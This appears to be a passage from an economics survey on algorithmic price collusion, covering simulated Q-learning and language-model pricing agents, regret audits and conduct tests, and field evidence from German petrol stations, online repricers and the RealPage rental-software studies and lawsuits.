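*Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time* (Luo, Schoepflin and Wang, 2026) studies whether firms would choose algorithms that lead to high prices. It treats the choice as a game in which each firm picks a pretrained pricing policy and a rule for adapting it. It measures regret as the profit a firm loses by choosing a particular strategy when its rival draws from an equilibrium mix of strategies. A firm with zero regret had no better strategy available, but prices can still be very high.

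The researchers trained 1,000 Q-learning policies in pairs and selected three groups: those that colluded little, those that colluded but were easy to exploit, and those that colluded and still did well against a rival playing its best response. They combined each group with fast, medium or slow learning and added agents that started from random policies. Agents then played against unfamiliar partners for 10,000 rounds, which is about three months if prices change every 15 minutes.

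When both sellers had a cost of 1, the equilibrium mix contained only collusive policies, about half of which were exploitable and learned fast. Average Δ was around 0.50 in this equilibrium and about 0.70 in another, where both sellers chose the exploitable, fast-learning policies. Agents that had trained together exceeded 0.80 with little or no further learning, which Luo and colleagues suggest could be a sign of prior coordination.

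This result depended on costs. When both firms' costs were 0.8, there was also an equilibrium in which both chose policies that led to little collusion. When one firm's cost was 1 and the other's was 0.8, the lower-cost firm chose such policies and collusion did not last. Calvano and colleagues had found a Δ of about 0.76 with a larger cost difference, but their agents had identical learning settings and had trained together.

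Luo and colleagues also tested language models for 50 rounds, using prompts like those of Fish and colleagues. They varied the strategic advice in the prompt and the history of earlier games that the model could read. Two of six combinations formed the equilibrium mix:

- The model received no advice and read a history of play against a robustly collusive Q-learner. This combination had a weight of 56 per cent.
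- The model received advice to predict its rival's strategy and respond to it, and read a history of play against a rival that copied its last move. This combination had a weight of 44 per cent.

A model with neither advice nor history had a regret of 0.059 per round, more than four times that of the worst Q-learning strategy when both costs were 1. Models with more collusive histories tended to return to high prices even after a rival had exploited them. The test covered only six combinations and 50 rounds, but it suggests that a firm can make collusion more likely by choosing which past games to show the model.

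The equilibrium also depends on which strategies the firms can choose from, and Luo and colleagues assume that each firm knows its rival's cost. They found no credible threats between the trained policies, so punishment did not sustain the high prices. A firm could still reasonably choose a collusive algorithm in this game.

### Comparison with θ

| | θ estimated from market data | Regret audit | Bidding screens |
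|---|---|---|---|
| Data needed | Prices, quantities and suitable shifts in demand | One seller's prices, sales and price probabilities, and a range for its cost | Every firm's bids in many auctions |
| Who may look guilty without colluding | Sellers short of capacity | Sellers that experiment too little, learn badly or plan ahead | Firms that bid carelessly |
| What the method may miss | High prices that don't respond to demand | High prices that fit a higher plausible cost | Collusion that leaves no obviously better bid |
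| How sellers could game it | Hold the price steady when demand shifts | Act as though costs were higher | Arrange losing bids to look competitive |

Two cases from earlier sections show where examining decisions helps. Agents that hold their price at 46 through a boom produce an estimated θ of zero. But if they sell identical products, each could nearly double its profit by undercutting the others, so they would fail a regret audit with adequate records. When sellers charge 46 because each has only 27 units, θ is 0.67 but they have no regret.

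The audit does worse when current choices affect future profit. An agent that holds back a seat to sell later appears to have passed up a profitable sale, unless the auditor counts the seat's future value as a cost. An estimate of θ has a similar problem, and so does a Rivers–Vuong test if none of the candidate models allows for planning.

Regret is also a poor measure of how much buyers are losing. For the two quantity-setting agents, a price 15 per cent above the Cournot level produces a regret of only 2 per cent of profit. Halving the price rise cuts regret by about three quarters, whereas θ and the price-gain index change roughly in line with the price. An auditor who allows a little regret because learning algorithms make small mistakes may therefore also allow noticeable price increases.

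Firms can defeat all of these methods by agreeing to give their algorithms a false cost. If both agents in the example market are told that their marginal cost is 19 instead of 10, they can compete as Cournot sellers, still charge 46, and pass any audit whose cost range includes 19. Bresnahan's method would also fail, because the agents would respond to every change in demand exactly as Cournot sellers with that cost would.

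## Evidence from deployed pricing software

Researchers who study real markets can rarely see a seller's costs or code, and often don't know which sellers use pricing software. They have still measured the software's effects at German petrol stations, on online marketplaces and in American apartment buildings. Only the apartment study included a formal conduct test.

### Petrol stations in Germany

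Pricing software became widely available to German petrol stations in 2017. Assad, Clark and colleagues had no record of which stations adopted it, so *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (2024) infers adoption from structural breaks (abrupt changes) in a station's pricing habits, such as how often it changed its price and how quickly it reacted to rivals. Most of the breaks occurred around the time the software became available.

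Assad and colleagues studied petrol stations that adopted pricing software. They could measure margins without estimating costs because wholesale petrol prices are observable. In 2020, they found that in markets with two stations, margins didn't change when one station adopted the software and rose by 28 per cent when both did. The rise began about a year after both had adopted it. In a 2021 draft, they reported that adoption raised margins only at stations with local competitors.

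Monopolists did not gain, as they should have if the software simply helped each station set a better price. The result for a single adopter resembles the laboratory finding that two language models charged less when only one could see its rival's past prices. The delay suggests that the programs learned to charge more, although managers may also have changed the settings or come to trust the software more. A station that changes its price ten times a day makes fewer than 4,000 changes in a year, so a basic Q-learner with no prior training could not have learned this quickly.

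A 28 per cent rise in margin does not convert directly into θ or Δ, because the study does not provide a joint-profit benchmark. For scale, raising the Nash margin by 28 per cent in Calvano and colleagues' logit market would give a price of 1.605 and a price gain of 0.29. The Q-learners in that market had a price gain more than twice as large.

The main objection is that a structural break does not prove that a station bought software, because a new manager or pricing policy could also change a station's habits and its margin. Stations that adopt may also differ from the rest in other ways, so Assad and colleagues used adoption by a chain's headquarters as an instrument. This works only if headquarters changed nothing else that affected margins at the same time. Monopolists' margins did not change, which offers some reassurance, since a general change of policy would probably have affected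 them too.

The data also cannot show how the higher margins arose. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Clark and Ershov, 2023) discusses the possibility that a software supplier acts as a hub through which its customers coordinate. Prices would then rise because rivals share a supplier, even if their programs learned nothing about one another.

### Repricing tools on online marketplaces

Many online sellers use repricers, programs that set prices by applying a fixed rule to rivals' prices and usually do not learn. Musolff found in *Algorithmic Pricing, Price Wars, and Tacit Collusion* that firms cut their prices by about 17 per cent when they started using a repricer, and that market prices fell by about 10 per cent.

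Repricer suppliers then developed "resetting" strategies, which regularly raise a seller's price to encourage competitors to raise theirs. When a seller adopted one in a market with fewer than six serious competitors, market prices eventually rose by 11.4 per cent. If both changes occurred in the same market, its price would end up within 1 per cent of where it started. A comparison of prices before and after adoption could therefore show no effect, even though the software first intensified competition and then weakened it.

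Resetting produces price cycles like those of Klein's Q-learners. In Musolff's preferred model, sellers choose strategies that set prices for them, much as firms chose pricing rules in the earlier examples. The model predicts that the average price over a cycle equals the monopoly price. However, these cycles were still rare in the data.

### Two effects of rental software

RealPage sells software that recommends rents to landlords. Its main product in the period studied was YieldStar. A rival program, Lease Rent Options (LRO), had a similar market share until RealPage bought it in December 2017. Managers reportedly accept 80 to 90 per cent of the recommended rents.

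In *Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals*, Calder-Wang and Kim (2026) compiled annual rents and occupancy rates for buildings in 50 American metropolitan areas from 2005 to 2019. They used archived conference surveys, press releases and social media to work out which management companies had adopted pricing software and when. By 2019, adopters managed about a quarter of the buildings and 34 per cent of the flats.

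The software could change rents by helping each landlord respond faster to demand or by recommending rents that maximise its users' combined profit. These two explanations lead to different predictions.

| Comparison | Faster response to demand | Joint profit maximisation |
|---|---|---|
| Adopters and non-adopters in a slump | Adopters have lower rents and fuller buildings | Adopters have higher rents and emptier buildings |
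| Adopters and non-adopters in a boom | Adopters have higher rents and emptier buildings | Adopters have higher rents and emptier buildings |
| Adopters in areas where more landlords use the software | Rents and occupancy move in the same direction | Rents are higher and occupancy is lower |

During the recession of 2008–2010, adopters of the software charged less than comparable non-adopters and filled more flats. In the recovery of 2014–2016, they charged more and had more vacancies. The software therefore made rents more responsive. Data from the recovery alone could not have shown whether it also coordinated rents, because responsive pricing and coordination both predict higher rents in a boom.

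Calder-Wang and Kim then compared neighbourhoods within the same metropolitan area and rent bracket. Adopters charged higher rents and had lower occupancy where more buildings used the same program. The share of buildings using the other program made no significant difference.

Harrington (2024) proposes a related test of whether firms coordinated their decisions to adopt software. The average price that adopters charge should rise with the number of adopters if firms coordinated, but not if they decided independently. The rental data show the predicted rise, but software that merely responds to strong demand would also produce it. The fall in occupancy makes that explanation unlikely. However, higher local costs could both raise rents and lower occupancy, so the researchers went on to test conduct formally.

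### The demand model and the conduct test

The test needs to know where renters would go if a building raised its rent. Calder-Wang and Kim estimated this for ten cities from 2009 to 2019. In their model, renter i values flat type j at

uᵢⱼ = αᵢpⱼ + Xⱼβᵢ + ξⱼ + εᵢⱼ,

where p is the rent, X lists features such as the number of bedrooms and the building's age, ξ is quality that the researchers can't observe, and ε is personal taste. The effect of rent, αᵢ, varies with income, and βᵢ varies with characteristics such as age and household size. Each renter takes the option with the highest value, which may be a home outside the data. Census records of who lives in which kind of flat helped to pin down these preferences.

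The median building has an elasticity of 3.26. If all the buildings in the data raised their rents together, the elasticity would be only 1.30. Of the renters who leave a building, 21 per cent move to another building in the data and the rest choose a home outside it.

The researchers then assume that each owner puts a weight, κ, on the profits of every other owner using the same program. A κ of 0 means ordinary price competition, and a κ of 1 means joint profit maximisation among users. The program doesn't recommend rents to non-adopters, so κ is 0 between adopters and non-adopters. Adopters' markups can then be calculated from observed rents without explaining how non-adopters set their rents.

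Marginal cost can rise steeply in this model as a building fills up. This accounts for buildings that may charge a high rent simply because they have few flats left.

The instruments come from the demand model. They reflect features of competing buildings, such as age, quality class and number of bedrooms, which affect how much an owner can charge but should not affect the cost of running that owner's building. Following Backus and colleagues, the researchers use these features to predict the difference between the two models' markups. They then apply the Rivers–Vuong test, set up so that a statistic above 1.96 favours coordination.

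| Users tested | Period | Test statistic | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRO users | 2009–2017 | 2.67 | Favours joint profit maximisation |
| YieldStar users | 2009–2017 | 2.93 | Favours joint profit maximisation |
| All users after the acquisition | 2018–2019 | 1.48 | Neither model significantly favoured |
| Coordination between LRO and YieldStar users | 2009–2017 | Below 1.96 | Neither model significantly favoured |

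The results for 2009–2017 also held when the researchers treated all buildings under one management company as a single seller, so ordinary joint management doesn't explain them. The weak result after the acquisition fits other evidence that RealPage kept the two programs separate for some time.

The test is better at rejecting ordinary competition than at measuring the degree of coordination. When Calder-Wang and Kim compared weights (κ) of 0.9 and 1 on other landlords' profits, the statistics were 0.8 for one group of users and 2.0 for the other. The first figure does little to distinguish the two weights.

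The result also depends on the instruments being unrelated to costs. If new luxury buildings appear in neighbourhoods where wages and maintenance costs are also rising, the test could mistake higher costs for a different markup. Errors in the adoption data are less worrying. The researchers know only who managed each building in 2019, so they probably count some early non-adopters as adopters, but they argue that this makes coordination harder to find.

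### Other explanations for the markup

Calder-Wang and Kim could not inspect the software, and they say their test detects prices consistent with joint profit maximisation, not coordination itself. They list several ways such prices could arise. A developer might have programmed the software to maximise joint profit, or the software might have learned to do so. The software might also have underestimated how many renters leave when rents rise, because it did not account for competitors or did not separate the effects of price and demand.

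Pricing software that underestimates the elasticity of demand would raise rents without any coordination. The same mistake raised prices for the two agents that ignored each other and settled at a Δ of 0.64. None of the models Calder-Wang and Kim compared includes this mistake, so their test cannot rule it out.

Sharing information could also change rents without collusion. Landlords who learn more about demand from a common program may change their rents in similar ways, even if each still maximises only its own profit. The conduct test described above cannot distinguish this from collusion because it assumes that everyone has the same information about the market. Calder-Wang, Igami and colleagues (2026) try to separate the two effects in *Information Sharing vs. Collusive Coordination*.

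The test also assumes a single round of competition. Annual data would hide a short price war and can't show whether landlords feared retaliation. A landlord who lets a flat for a year also gives up the chance to let it next month at a higher rent. Calder-Wang and Kim consider such concerns less important for long leases than for airline seats, but they warn against using their test in markets where timing matters more.

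The estimates for non-adopters show how easily slow price adjustment can look like coordination. Non-adopters' markups were 1.49 times the one-round Nash level in 2009–2011, then fell to 0.79 times that level in 2012–2015 and 0.71 times in 2016–2019. Landlords who were slow to cut rents in the slump and slow to raise them afterwards would produce this pattern. An evaluator with data only from the slump might have concluded that the landlords without software were colluding, rather than those with it.

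### The size of the effect

The average difference between the joint-profit and competitive markups was $13.60 per flat per month in 2009 and $24.90 in 2019, when more landlords had adopted the software. The 2019 difference would have been $53.10 if all of RealPage's users had maximised profit together instead of in two separate groups.

A rough calculation shows why the figure isn't larger. If a flat rents for $1,500 and its owner faces an elasticity of 3.26, the markup would be about $460. If 21 per cent of departing renters move to another building in the data, and about a third of the flats in those buildings use the software, about 7 per cent of departing renters go to a fellow adopter. An owner who counted fellow adopters' profits would therefore treat losing a renter as about $30 less costly. Most of the $460 comes from renters' reluctance to move and would exist without coordination.

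Calder-Wang and Kim apply the $24.90 to 4.2 million flats across the country and report a total of $1.5 billion a year, but their own figures give $105 million a month, or about $1.26 billion a year. They consider the estimate a lower bound because non-adopters would probably raise their rents too. The estimate assumes that the ten cities are typical and that the conduct found in 2009–2017 continued.

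Estimates of this kind are sensitive to the demand model. The White House's *The Cost of Anticompetitive Pricing Algorithms in Rental Housing* (2024) estimated the effect of coordination alone, leaving out any benefit from more responsive rents. According to the Council of Economic Advisers' *Appendix for CEA Issue Brief* (2024), the estimate used a value between two elasticities, 4.79 for a single building and 1.93 for all buildings, depending on the share of flats using the software. Both elasticities came from a 2024 draft of Calder-Wang and Kim's paper.

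If that share is 25 per cent and marginal cost is constant, this method implies that coordination raises rents by 4.9 per cent. With the 2026 draft's elasticities of 3.26 and 1.30, the figure is 8.5 per cent. Revising the demand estimates therefore raises the estimated effect by almost three quarters, with no change in the landlords' conduct.

### The RealPage cases

The Justice Department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025), which explains a proposed settlement with RealPage, describes allegations that landlords agreed to share nonpublic data about their leases through the company's software, and to use it in a way that aligned their pricing. The government also accused RealPage of monopolising the market for such software. American authorities have not accused the company of causing a particular markup.

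The Justice Department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2026), filed in July, makes similar allegations against Willow Bridge, which manages more than 240,000 flats. Willow Bridge allegedly sent RealPage daily information about its leases for use in competitors' pricing, and received recommendations that drew on competitors' information.

The remedies follow from this definition. With limited exceptions, RealPage's software may not use competing landlords' nonpublic data when it recommends a rent. RealPage may train its models only on data that are at least 12 months old and do not come from active leases. It may not stop landlords from rejecting a recommendation, and any limits on rent increases must also apply to decreases. Willow Bridge must let the government inspect the code of its own pricing software. None of these terms sets a maximum markup, so a landlord that obeyed them could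 still charge the joint-profit rent.

The Justice Department's proposed judgment against RealPage contains no admission of wrongdoing. In May, *Feds Say RealPage Deal Fixes Rental Pricing Concerns* (Perlman, 2026) reported that the government was defending the settlement in court against criticism that it was inadequate. Law360's *States Say DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't Affect Their Claims* describes a separate dispute over whether the settlement ends several states' claims.

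Renters also sued RealPage and about 50 large landlords. *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters* (Strupp, 2026) reports that a federal court has approved settlements of nearly $360 million in that case. That is about three and a half months of the extra markup that Calder-Wang and Kim estimate, but a settlement also reflects the risk of losing at trial and does not measure harm.

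Before the settlement, the court had decided to judge the landlords' alleged conduct under the "rule of reason," which asks whether an agreement harmed competition on balance. American courts apply this test to agreements other than straightforward price-fixing, which they treat as illegal whatever its effects. *Algorithmic Pricing, Rising Rents, and the Future of Antitrust Law* (2026) explains that the court chose the rule of reason because landlords had joined at different times, had not communicated directly, kept some control over rents and had no way to enforce a conspiracy.

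A conduct estimate can be useful under the rule of reason because it bears on whether prices rose and by how much. The difference between competitive and joint-profit markups could also help a court calculate damages. Calder-Wang and Kim could not obtain the code or internal documents, but they suggest that a positive test could justify a deeper investigation in which an authority would demand them.

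An estimate of the conduct parameter, κ, cannot establish that landlords had an agreement. The conduct test favoured joint profit maximisation for users of both LRO and YieldStar, although YieldStar collected competitors' confidential data automatically and LRO relied on information that landlords entered by hand. Either LRO's users entered enough sensitive information to coordinate, which the Justice Department says had sometimes happened, or something other than shared data raised their markups. A low κ would not show that the landlords had acted lawfully either, since an agreement to share data might be unlawful even if it had little effect on rents.

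### Field evidence on language models

None of these field studies covers agents built on language models. The German software dates from 2017, and the rental data end in 2019. Even RealPage's newer product, AI Revenue Management, uses its three AI models to predict how many people will apply for flats or renew their leases, which is different from having a language model read past prices and choose the next one.

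Keppo and colleagues noted that large-scale public data on language models in pricing is lacking. Their laboratory results therefore have no counterpart yet from a market with real buyers. A marketplace that recorded which sellers use such agents could repeat the German comparison between markets with no adopters, one adopter and two. Its records would also show the adoption dates, which Assad and colleagues had to infer.
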